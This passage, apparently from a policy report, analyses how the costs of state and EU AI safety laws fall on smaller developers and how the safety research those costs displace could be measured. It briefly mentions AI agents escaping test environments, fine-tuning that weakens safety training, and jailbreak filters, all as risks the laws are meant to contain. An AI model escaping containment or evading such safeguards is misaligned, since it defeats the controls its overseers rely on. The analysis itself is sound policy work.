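A job applicant is unlikely to complain about software she doesn't know about, so complaints were a poor way to enforce this law. A member of the public is even less likely to notice that an AI developer has skipped a safety test. Complaints could work better if they came from the developer's own staff, who can see what happened.

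New York City's mandate fell short at an earlier stage than Ontario's, because too few employers visibly carried out the procedure for anyone to learn whether it reduces discrimination. The mandate probably displaced little other work, since employers that ignore an audit requirement spend no staff time on it. The burden falls on the employers that take the law seriously. If AI safety laws had the same weakness, the developers with the most conscientious safety staff could lose the most research time, while less careful competitors lost none.

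State AI safety laws should be easier to enforce in some respects. Their thresholds for computing power and revenue give a company less room to decide that the law doesn't apply to it, and officials have to watch only a few companies instead of every employer in a city. Checking whether a developer's tests were any good is harder, because it requires expertise that the agency may not have.

### Why some requirements worked

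Neither of the hospital reporting studies measured harm to patients, so they can't help explain which requirements make people safer. The other cases differ in who checked the practice, how directly it could prevent harm, and who wanted it:

| Case | Who checked the practice | Path from practice to less harm | Who chose it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist, eight hospitals | Researchers on site | Short | Hospitals, with a local leader | Large fall in deaths, no comparison group |
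| Checklist, Ontario | Hospitals themselves | Short | Province | No significant change |
| Checklist, Scotland | National program | Short | Government, with local champions | 39% fewer deaths, other measures at the same time |
| OHSAS 18001 | Outside certifiers | Long | Companies | About 20% fewer injuries |
| California inspections | State inspectors on site | Short | State | 9.4% fewer injuries |
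| New York City bias audits | City, mainly after complaints | Long | City | Few audits posted |

In every case with a measured gain, someone outside the organization or brought in for the purpose checked what was actually happening. Ontario relied on hospitals' own figures, and New York City did little checking. This is the most consistent pattern in the table, though six cases from different fields can't prove that checking caused the gains.

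Mandating a safety practice helps more when the practice is directly linked to the harm it is meant to prevent. An inspector who finds a saw without a guard, for example, knows what injury it could cause and what would prevent it. A direct link isn't enough by itself, since Ontario and Scotland used the same checklist with different results. Practices with a less direct link can also help, as OHSAS 18001 seems to have done.

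Local support seems to matter most when a practice depends on people's cooperation. An inspector can see whether a saw has a guard, whatever the owner thinks of the rule. It is harder to make a surgeon listen when a nurse raises a concern, and a surgeon who thinks the checklist is pointless can complete it without listening to anyone.

AI safety requirements include both kinds. Blocking a test environment's access to the internet is more like the saw. An outside inspector could try to get out and would soon have some evidence of whether the block works, even if the developer's engineers resented the visit. Using a risk report to make a developer look honestly at its weakest safeguards is more like the conversation in the operating room. An inspector who only confirms that the report exists can't tell whether the developer did this, and Ontario's health ministry was in the same position.

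When developers write their own frameworks, their staff can design procedures they believe in, a chance Ontario's surgeons didn't have. But the present state laws leave much of the checking to the developers. The yearly audits in Illinois could change that if auditors test the safeguards directly. If they only compare documents, the developer's engineers will spend time preparing for the audit, and the state still won't know whether an agent can escape.

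## How do the costs fall on smaller developers?

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, meaning it doesn't grow with a company's sales. An auditor reviewing a safety framework has much the same document to read whether the developer has a thousand customers or a billion. California's SB 53, for example, requires every large developer's framework to cover the same ten subjects, from dangerous capabilities to the security of model weights.

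Suppose a requirement costs each developer $1 million a year:

| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% |
| $100 million | 1% |
| $500 million | 0.2% |
| $10 billion | 0.01% |

A safety practice that costs $1 million a year takes 10% of revenue at a company with $10 million in annual revenue and 0.01% at a company with $10 billion. The larger company brings in $1 million in less than an hour. The smaller company could have used the money to employ four more engineers, if each costs $250,000 a year.

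In practice, part of the cost does grow with the company, because a larger developer usually has more models to assess and uses them more widely. If F is the fixed cost, R is revenue and v is the extra cost per dollar of revenue, then

cost as a share of revenue = F/R + v

If F is $1 million and v is 0.1%, the shares are 10.1% and 0.11%, so the larger share is about 90 times the smaller, down from 1,000 times.

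Legislators can limit the share of revenue that companies spend on fixed compliance costs by exempting those with revenue below a threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators raised SB 53's threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opposition. For a fixed cost of $1 million, that lowered the most a covered company could pay from 1% of its revenue to 0.2%.

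### Who is above the lines

California, New York and Illinois use the same two tests to classify AI developers. A frontier developer is anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue is included, so a small lab controlled by a technology giant counts as large under these laws.

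According to a legal summary on JD Supra, New York's original RAISE Act counted a developer as large if it had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for such models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. A lab with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell yet would have counted as large under the original law, but it doesn't under the amended one.

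Frontier developers below the revenue line still have some duties, as the texts of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* show:

| Duty | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report for each new model | Yes | Yes |
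| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Safety framework | No | Yes |
| Summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Ownership statement and fees (New York, Illinois) | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit (Illinois) | No | Yes |

The basic transparency report needs only seven facts, such as the model's release date, its intended uses and the languages it supports, so an employee could probably write one in an afternoon. Incident reports are harder because New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours, and a small lab may have nobody to spare during an emergency. However, the main penalty clauses in all three laws name only large developers.

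Those penalties take a larger share of revenue from the smallest of the large developers. The maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, is 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold and 0.01% for one with $10 billion. The fees might also fall more heavily on the smallest of these companies. New York and Illinois charge each large developer a "pro rata" share of the cost of administering the law, but the fee clauses don't specify whether that share depends on revenue or on the number of developers.

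The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, regardless of the developer's revenue. But the Act calls for simpler and cheaper ways for small companies to comply, and the code of practice allows exempting them from some reporting commitments. A small developer above the EU's threshold therefore has more to do than it would in California, but less than a large European developer.

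### Can a small company reach the compute line?

Supporters of these laws argue that they leave small companies alone because nobody can train a frontier model cheaply. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, runs at 40% of that speed in practice and rents for $2 an hour. Then 10^26 operations take

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds

or about 69 million chip-hours, at a cost of roughly $140 million. Staff, data and failed experiments would add to that. A company that lives on $10 million of revenue can't afford it, so the 10% in the first table describes almost no one who is subject to the state laws. At the same prices, a model would reach the EU's line for about $14 million, which is within the means of a well-funded startup.

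Compute thresholds will cover more models as computing gets cheaper and developers use more of it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These are counts of models, not developers, so most could still come from a few rich companies.

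Compute is also an imperfect sign of danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed DeepSeek's R1 among the most capable models of March 2025. DeepSeek built R1 on a model whose main training run took only about 3 × 10^24 operations, by the usual estimate from model size and training data. A threshold low enough to include R1 would also have included many ordinary models. The report called thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommended that governments be ready to replace the measure as well as update the number.

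SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether a company can tell before it starts training that the law will apply. Knowing this in advance would help small developers in particular, since they have less money to spend on finding out. But the department can only make recommendations, so the definitions won't change unless the legislature acts.

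### How costs reach companies below the lines

Most small AI companies adapt other developers' models. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, estimate that thousands of companies and individuals do this, and attribute the number to how little capital it requires. One common method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a much smaller dataset. It typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training.

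California and New York count someone as a frontier developer only if that person has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass a set threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning of another company's model falls far short. The Illinois definition omits the wording about the person's own use, and the law counts the computing power used for later modifications together with that of the original training run, so a cautious startup might pay a lawyer to confirm that it isn't responsible for the original run. The EU has a clearer test. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

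These companies can make a model more dangerous, sometimes by accident. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data weakened a model's safety training. They also found surprisingly few verified cases of a modification causing real harm. They recommend starting with voluntary guidance, along with duties on the original developers to reduce the risk from modifications. They would add direct duties only for modifiers who could still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

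Duties on the original developers can still restrict small companies. If a large developer is held responsible for what others do with its model, it may forbid useful changes along with dangerous ones. A startup that wants to adapt the model for hospitals then can't build its product, even though it has no compliance paperwork of its own.

Safety requirements also reach smaller developers through contracts. For example, Anthropic's partner companies had to run its jailbreak filters, although that requirement came from Anthropic's own policy. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) advises companies that build on or buy AI tools to discuss testing, security and incident reporting with their suppliers, because it expects these subjects to shape future contracts. This prediction comes from a law firm, and law firms earn money from such discussions. Nobody seems to have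 measured how much work these clauses create for small customers.

Rules on the use of AI probably affect more small companies than the frontier laws do. New York City's bias-audit law, for example, applies to employers that use hiring software, regardless of how much computing power went into it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the trade group's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Matt Schruers, who heads the group, warned about the burden on smaller businesses. Keith reports that his main example was online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it. His warning may be right about those laws, but it hardly applies to SB 53, which exempts nearly every small business in the country.

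The Illinois audits could also raise the price of outside safety testing for developers that don't have to be audited. An auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models, and there are few such people. A small lab that wants an outsider to test its safeguards would have to compete with the largest developers for them. A richer company could also hire the small lab's only evaluator to help write risk reports. The large developer would then keep its own research going partly by slowing research at the small lab.

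A company that grows past $500 million in revenue takes on the heavier duties in all three states at about the same time. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a frontier developer that first passed $500 million during 2028 would count as a large developer from January 1, 2029. Illinois would require it to have a framework immediately and to hire an auditor from around early April. The company would be able to predict this from its own sales figures. It could also reuse much of the work across states, since Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as substantially harmonized.

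### What happened to small companies under other laws

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, restricts how both small and large companies collect and use personal data. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the regulation drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimated that long-run app use would be about a third lower than without the regulation.

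The fall in new apps matters more for AI than the exits do, because an app that was never built might have become popular, while one that exits may have been abandoned by its owner years ago. The study's estimates don't subtract any gain in privacy. Some of the missing apps may have depended on collecting data that the regulation was meant to protect, in which case losing them was part of the benefit.

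These results are a poor guide to SB 53's effects, because a single programmer can become subject to the GDPR by writing an app, whereas becoming a frontier developer takes about $140 million. The results are more useful as a warning about rules on AI use, or about what might happen if legislators removed the size limits.

Exemptions change which companies carry the heaviest burden. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic used records of the jobs at American workplaces, and of the tasks each job involves, to estimate the share of the wage bill spent on complying with regulations. It averaged 1.34% between 2002 and 2014. The share rose with the number of employees up to about 500 and then fell.

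This is probably because many rules exempt the smallest employers, while the largest can spread fixed costs over more workers. But the study counted only employees' wages, and small companies often hire outside lawyers and accountants instead, so their costs may be closer to those of mid-sized companies than the estimates suggest.

The frontier laws could produce a similar peak just above $500 million in revenue. A developer of that size would need the same framework as a company 20 times its size, and would probably have a smaller safety team to write it. Safety research could suffer most at companies too large for the exemption but too small to have separate compliance staff.

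### Do large developers gain from heavy rules?

A rule that costs a large company little but its smaller rivals a lot may give the large company an advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking this kind of advantage by spreading fear, and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting startups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that California's AI safety law, SB 53, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

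The record of large developers mostly doesn't fit Sacks's claim, which implies that they should favor expensive duties and oppose exemptions for small companies. The industry resisted mandatory outside evaluation, although a yearly audit is the sort of fixed cost that would hurt a small rival. In 2026, the trade group that Schruers heads, whose members include some of the largest technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it.

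Anthropic supported SB 53 and has since drafted a federal bill that would require regular outside evaluation. According to Baker Botts, the policy framework behind that bill would apply the rules only to developers that build very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. A company trying to keep startups out of the market would be unlikely to exempt them. The research budget threshold would, however, cover a rich lab with no sales, which escapes the heavier duties in the state laws.

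Anthropic could still gain over its large competitors. It already does much of what SB 53 requires, so complying costs it less than it would cost a developer starting from scratch. The draft bill would also override some state laws, which would save Anthropic work. But a company that wanted safer AI might propose the same bill so that its less careful competitors would have to take the same precautions. The lobbying record isn't enough to tell these motives apart, but it does make the accusation about startups look weak, at least for laws with high size thresholds.

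The accusation would be more plausible if large developers began asking for lower limits, or for licenses that every developer would need before training a model. It would also gain support if they defended a costly procedure after their own safety staff concluded that it didn't work.

### Does losing a small developer make AI less safe?

Some people who worry about accidents would be glad to see fewer frontier developers. Each new developer is another company whose agents might escape from a test or whose model weights might be stolen, and more competitors put more pressure on everyone to release models quickly. A new developer that can't afford to write a plan for containing its models may not be able to afford to contain them either. If a requirement to write one keeps that developer out of the market, customers lose a product and some competition, but the chance of a serious accident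 falls.

Others would point to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Eleven other companies later adopted safety policies like its own. If high fixed costs had kept Anthropic out, those policies might have come later or not at all. Current state laws would not have kept it out, because they exempt new companies with little revenue from their heavier duties. Small companies that never train a frontier model can also contribute to safety. Williams and colleagues note that companies adapting other developers' models sometimes find safety problems and invent fixes.

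Both answers can be right about different companies, so the net effect on safety depends on how many of each kind a requirement keeps out. Suppose it deters ten developers, one of which would have invented a better way to contain AI agents. The whole industry would have copied the method, cutting the yearly chance of a serious accident by 0.3 percentage points. If each of the ten would also have added 0.02 points of risk, keeping them all out raises the yearly chance of an accident by 0.1 points. It lowers that chance by 0.1 points if each would have added 0.04.

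No one has counted the developers that gave up a frontier model because of a safety law, and under the current limits there may be none. A count alone wouldn't settle the question, because it would include both careful and reckless companies, and an abandoned project leaves little evidence of which kind of company was behind it.

Exempting smaller developers from some requirements also carries a risk. In SB 53's findings, California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but warned that those companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. Under the law, a lab with a dangerous model and $400 million in revenue has to publish which languages the model supports, but doesn't have to publish how it would keep the model under control.

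## How large are the published cost estimates, and what do they omit?

Published estimates of the cost of AI rules range from 0.1% of the cost of training a model to 17% of all spending on AI. The estimates differ mostly because they cover different things. The lowest cover safety tests at a few very rich developers, while the highest cover European rules on uses such as software that screens job applicants or grades students. Nearly everyone who has published a figure wanted a particular law to pass or fail, so the inputs matter more than the totals.

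### Safety tests as a share of training costs

*The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) estimates that a good set of tests for one model costs about $235,000, or 0.12% of the estimated $191 million Google spent training Gemini. Wilson worked for the Center for AI Policy and wanted Congress to require such tests. She expected their share of the total cost to shrink as training became more expensive.

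A year later, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) reached almost the same percentage from much larger numbers. Alexander guessed that the evaluators METR and Apollo Research spend $5 million and $15 million a year. Companies pay higher salaries than nonprofits, so he allowed $25 million for a developer that did the same work itself. He expected GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. Testing would add at most 0.1% to that cost.

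The two percentages match partly by luck. Alexander's testing cost is about 100 times Wilson's, and his training run costs about 130 times as much as hers. Her testing figure is also for one set of tests, while his is for a year's work by two organizations.

Alexander then asked some people at AI labs whether 0.1% seemed right. They said most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for the next round of demands, which he expected to be outside audits and chip location checks. He argued that even 2% would only reduce America's advantage over China in computing power from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

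He counts himself among the people asking for these rules, so a low estimate helps his case. To his credit, he raised his estimate tenfold after asking lab staff who knew more, but he doesn't name them, say how many he asked, or explain how they arrived at 1%.

Rohit Krishnan replied in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, on his blog Strange Loop Canon, that the calculation works only if a company can hire evaluators without affecting anyone else's work. In practice, he wrote, the extra work creates "coordination friction" that slows the whole organization. His example is Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but which he thinks slows the business by far more than that.

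Krishnan has not measured that slowdown, and he accepts that the lawyers may prevent enough trouble to be worth it. He also had Claude assign probabilities to 1,024 possible futures, but said he wasn't suggesting the results were accurate. He is therefore relying on an analogy, while Alexander relies on a conversation. The 1% already includes complexity and delay, so they disagree less than it appears, and only about whether multiplying by ten was enough.

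The coordination that Anthropic's jailbreak defenses required gives Krishnan some support, although the disclosure that state laws mostly demand should involve fewer teams.

Friction also doesn't always make a company less safe. If a legal review delays a product launch by two weeks, the company loses sales, but its safety team may get two more weeks to test the product. If the review delays a repair to the company's monitoring software, an accident becomes more likely during those two weeks. Both delays add the same two weeks to an estimate of total delay, despite their different effects on safety.

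### Official hours and simulated hours

Governments usually base their cost estimates on hours of work. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, a study for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) compared official estimates of those hours with estimates from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. He asked the chatbots to act as a compliance officer at a company subject to each rule and to estimate the time needed.

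Two of the rules come from California's privacy law. One requires companies that handle personal information in risky ways to write risk assessments, and the other lets consumers opt out of automated decisions. The third, a federal proposal, would have required developers of advanced AI to report to the Commerce Department every quarter.

| Hours per company | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
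|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 (with Grok) | 400–580 (with Claude) |
| Risk assessments, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 (with Grok) | 150–240 (with Claude) |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |
| Federal reports, first year | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

Rinehart concludes that officials systematically underestimate the work, though ChatGPT's estimates were lower than the official figures for both automated decisions and federal reports.

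The estimates differ most for the later years. California's economists talked to people in the industry about the first year, then assumed that each later year would cost 15% to 30% as much. The chatbots' estimates included much more continuing work. Claude's estimate also divided the job into more parts, including staff training and technical evaluation, some of which officials may have overlooked.

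The prompt could also explain part of the difference, because a chatbot playing a compliance officer will probably describe a conscientious company, while many real companies will do the minimum. Because the chatbots learned from similar text, agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. But on the federal rule, the one closest to the frontier safety laws, Claude's answer was three times Grok's.

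Simulated hours are useful for finding tasks that an official estimate missed, but they can't show that the official total is wrong until someone compares them with hours companies have recorded.

Official estimates aren't much better supported. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined 200 federal paperwork estimates. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often based their estimates on their analysts' personal judgment.

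The federal AI proposal shows that a per-company estimate is of little use when the number of companies is uncertain. The Commerce Department expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total and the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies. Rinehart's figure of 333 hours per company assumes all 15. If the rule covered only five, each would need 1,000 hours, which is close to Claude's answer.

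Three trade groups told the department that 5,000 hours was much too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company told a trade publication that complying could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. At the official estimate of 333 hours, her figure works out to at least $1,700 an hour, so either the official estimate is far too low or hers is far too high.

Rinehart's ten-year totals for California look about ten times too high. He puts the cost of risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion, but the annual figures he quotes, $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year, add up to less than $0.8 billion over ten years, even without discounting. His total for automated decisions is too high by about the same factor. The hours in the table don't depend on this calculation.

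### Where the 17% figure came from

The best-known estimate for Europe started as a fairly careful calculation about a single imaginary product. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, worked for the European Commission, which was about to propose the AI Act. They took an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, then added up the staff time and purchases needed to meet five planned requirements:

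| Requirement | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users and authorities | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

Dividing €29,277 by €170,000 gives 17.2%. The first figure is a yearly cost and the second is a one-time development cost, so the percentage isn't a share of any company's budget.

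The 17% figure also applies only to a company that doesn't already do any of the required work, and only to "high-risk" systems, which Renda and colleagues assumed would be 10% of the total. They estimated that existing practice and learning would cut the cost by about 36% by 2025, which brings the 17% down to 11%. For that year, they projected EU compliance costs of €726 million, or about 1.1% of the €66.3 billion in AI investment.

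In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) used the same study to claim that the law would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. He worked for the Center for Data Innovation, which is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a group Tech Monitor calls a "pro-industry US think tank".

The €31 billion figure matches one row of Renda and colleagues' projections, which adds up to €31.3 billion for 2021 to 2025. That row assumes that AI investment grows fast, that the full €29,277 applies to every AI system in the EU, and that no company already does any of the required work. If only high-risk systems are counted and the work companies already do is subtracted, the total for the same years is €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with certification costs.

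In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), the Brussels think tank that led the original study, called the €30 billion claim a gross exaggeration for the two reasons above. CEPS was defending its own work, but its projections support the objection.

Mueller answered that his figure included the cost of a quality management system, a set of documented procedures that can cost hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had one. Mueller's defense applies better to his estimate of up to €400,000 for a small business with one high-risk product than to the €31 billion, because the row matching the €31 billion doesn't include quality management. He was more convincing in saying that the total depends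 on how many systems regulators treat as high-risk, which nobody knew in 2021.

Other publications have repeated the 17% figure without its conditions. A World Economic Forum article (2022) said the law would add 17% "on all AI spending". Marino and Lane (2026) wrote in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that compliance could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total expense, which is closer to the original estimate but still omits the limit to high-risk systems.

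The 17% figure does not apply to frontier models. Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of between four and five months of one person's time, plus some security testing, for a product that cost less than many AI labs pay one engineer in a year. For Alexander's $25 billion training run, 17% would be more than $4 billion, which nobody has suggested.

The €29,277 estimate may still be too low for the systems it does cover. It leaves out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, and it assumes staff time costs €32 an hour, which most of the experts at a workshop for the study thought was too low for AI specialists. Doubling the pay would raise the yearly cost to about €53,000, although it would also make the system more expensive to develop. The study acknowledges that it doesn't estimate "a major opportunity cost", the sales a company loses while it waits for certification. It also doesn't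 consider safety work that the company might drop.

Industry figures for small companies are moderately higher. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with 50 employees and no quality management system would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to bring one product to market. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* gives €320,000 to €600,000 for a company of the same size. An academic critique, *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, criticized both the Commission's analysis and the Center for Data Innovation's.

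### What the Commission expects to save

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act, partly to postpone its duties for high-risk systems, and the EU has since adopted a version of the amendments. The Commission estimated that its proposal would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026).

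No longer requiring companies to make sure their staff understand AI would save €222.75 million, just over half of the total. The later dates for high-risk systems would save €68 million to €204 million, and easier rules for mid-sized companies would save €2.5 million.

The savings from delay look small compared with the 2021 study's estimate that the high-risk duties and certification would cost about €1.5 billion in 2025. Suspending the duties for a year should save most of that. The Commission's figure may be lower because it counted only administrative costs, which would exclude much of the spending on testing and extra staff. The savings also end when the new deadlines arrive.

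When the Commission proposed the law, it estimated that compliance and administration would cost companies at most €10,000. Later, when it proposed to cut the law back, its staff wrote that several of the original estimates could be too low. Each assessment supported what the Commission was proposing at the time, but the later one may well be right. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and Niestadt reports that such delays had made compliance harder than expected.

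The Commission didn't carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" and warns that other effects could outweigh them. One such effect would be any harm the postponed duties could have prevented during the delay.

### The missing safety work

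| Estimate | Scope | Figure | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Tests of one model | $235,000, or 0.12% of Gemini's training cost | Delay, work by other teams |
| Alexander | Duties like those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 0.1% of training costs, raised to 1% | Allowance for tests developers already run |
| California, in Rinehart | Privacy risk assessments | 120 hours per business in the first year | Higher rates of outside consultants |
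| Commerce Department, in Rinehart | Quarterly reports by AI developers | 5,000 hours a year in total | Cost in dollars |
| Chatbots, in Rinehart | The same reports | 280–1,140 hours per developer | Any record of real hours |
| Renda and colleagues | One high-risk AI system in the EU | €29,277 a year | Outside legal advice, delayed sales |
| Mueller | All AI in the EU | €31 billion over five years | Existing practice, deterred investment |
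| Commission, in Niestadt | Savings from amending the AI Act | Up to €429.5 million a year | Harm the duties might have prevented |

None of these estimates separates out displaced safety work. The lab staff Alexander consulted came closest, because the "personnel" they mentioned may include safety researchers, but he doesn't say how much of the 1% those researchers would account for.

His estimate is also the only one in the table that addresses SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and his extra 1% for the next round of demands is the closest figure to a price for audits like those in Illinois. The closest estimate for the EU's code of practice is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which predates the code. It compared the cost of the draft Act's duties on general-purpose models with the total investment in building such a model.

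Expressing the cost as a share of training spending also makes the possible loss to safety work look small. One percent of a $25 billion training run is $250 million. Anthropic's safety research used very roughly $360 million of computing power in the first half of 2026, or about $720 million a year. If a developer like Anthropic had to take $250 million a year from its safety budget, it would lose the equivalent of about a third of that computing power. In practice, a developer would probably take much of the money from elsewhere, but readers can't tell how much from the percentage of training costs.

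Staff may be a tighter limit than money. According to the 2025 count of safety researchers, METR and Apollo together had more people than Anthropic's technical safety team. A developer that repeated the work of both organizations, as Alexander imagines, might need to hire about as many people as they employ, though the salaries would add very little to the cost of a training run.

Compliance cost estimates can also make a requirement look worse for safety than it is, because they count spending on safety work as a burden like any other. Human oversight and robustness account for 63% of Renda and colleagues' €29,277 estimate, including about €5,000 for outside security testing. If a company wouldn't otherwise have tested its system, that €5,000 pays for new safety work.

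## How could the displaced safety work be measured?

Analysts who estimate compliance costs usually stop once they have turned hours into money. To estimate displaced work, they would have to go back to the hours and ask whose they were. The calculation has five steps:

1. Count the hours that the requirement takes.
2. Subtract the business-as-usual share, meaning the hours the developer would have spent anyway.
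3. Find out how many of the remaining hours came from people who do safety work.
4. Identify what those people would otherwise have done.
5. Value that work in the same unit as the benefit of the requirement.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a state requires a yearly audit of a developer's safeguards. Preparing for the audit, answering the auditor's questions and responding to the findings takes the developer's staff 20,000 hours.

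### Counting the hours

Governments often count hours with a formula called the standard cost model. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), a manual for officials who assess new laws, gives a version that amounts to

yearly cost = time × rate × number of companies × frequency

Time is the number of hours a company spends meeting the obligation once. The rate is hourly pay plus overheads, which are 25% of pay by default. If the staff in the example earn $160 an hour, the rate is $200, and one audit a year costs this developer 20,000 hours × $200 = $4 million.

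The European Commission applies the formula to only part of what a company does to comply. If a factory has to keep a register of its emissions and also keep them below a limit, the formula covers the register, and officials estimate the cost of new filters separately. They also leave out the cost of testing a product for a certificate. For a safety plan, they leave out most of the work and count only gathering information about the risks and filing the plan.

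An official who followed these rules for an AI safety framework would count the hours spent filing it but not the hours spent running the tests it promises. Both tasks take evaluators away from their research, so an estimate of displaced work should include both.

Officials who follow the manual also assume that every company complies fully and is "normally efficient". These assumptions make laws easier to compare, but they could badly misstate displacement. A developer that ignores the audit displaces no safety work, and a disorganized one might spend twice the normal hours on it. Recorded hours would be a better measure of displacement.

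### What the developer would have done anyway

Suppose the developer would have spent 30% of the 20,000 hours even without the law, because it already ran some of the tests the auditor wants to see. The law then adds 14,000 hours, or $2.8 million.

In a European Commission example, a company must report all its greenhouse gas emissions under an EU law but would have had to report its carbon dioxide under national law anyway. The business-as-usual share, meaning the part of the reporting it would have done without the EU law, might then be 60%. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee (2020) measures a rule's effect against a "counterfactual", the world without the rule, and its guidance also covers what businesses do voluntarily.

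The best evidence is probably what an AI developer did in the year before the law. An analyst could list the developer's tests and documents from that year and see which of the auditor's demands they would have met. The analyst could also ask staff what they would drop if the legislature repealed the law, although a company that dislikes the audit has a reason to claim it would drop nearly everything.

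Overlapping laws make displaced safety work harder to measure. Suppose California and New York both require the same 1,000-hour report. Repealing only one law would save no time, so separate estimates would show that neither imposes a burden, yet repealing both would save 1,000 hours. An analyst should therefore estimate the laws' combined burden as well as the burden of each.

The share can also change, because according to the European Commission, a new cost may become business as usual once companies have built the requirement into their routines. The cost then drops out of the official estimate. But researchers who keep writing a report out of habit still spend time on it, so the report can keep displacing safety work after the estimate has fallen to zero.

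### Whose hours they were

If safety researchers supplied 60% of the 14,000 additional hours, the audit took 8,400 hours from them, or about 4.7 researcher-years at 1,800 working hours a year. Lawyers, compliance staff and product engineers supplied the other 5,600 hours, and few of them would otherwise have been doing safety research.

This calculation applies the 30% equally to every group, which may be wrong. Suppose researchers worked 12,000 of the original 20,000 hours. If all 6,000 business-as-usual hours were theirs, the audit took only 6,000 extra hours from them, or 3.3 researcher-years. If other staff did all the business-as-usual work, the audit took the full 12,000 hours from researchers, or 6.7 researcher-years. The analyst should therefore subtract the business-as-usual share separately for each group.

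The same steps work for computing power, with chip-hours in place of staff hours and the safety team's allocation in place of its members' time.

### How likely the audit must be to work

The example assumes that the researchers would have spent all 8,400 hours on safety research of average value. The displaced work is then worth 4.7 researcher-years, where one researcher-year means the risk reduction from an average year of one safety researcher's work.

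Suppose an audit that works reduces risk as much as 15 researcher-years would. The audit improves safety on balance if its chance of working times 15 is greater than 4.7. The break-even probability is therefore

4.7 ÷ 15 = 31%

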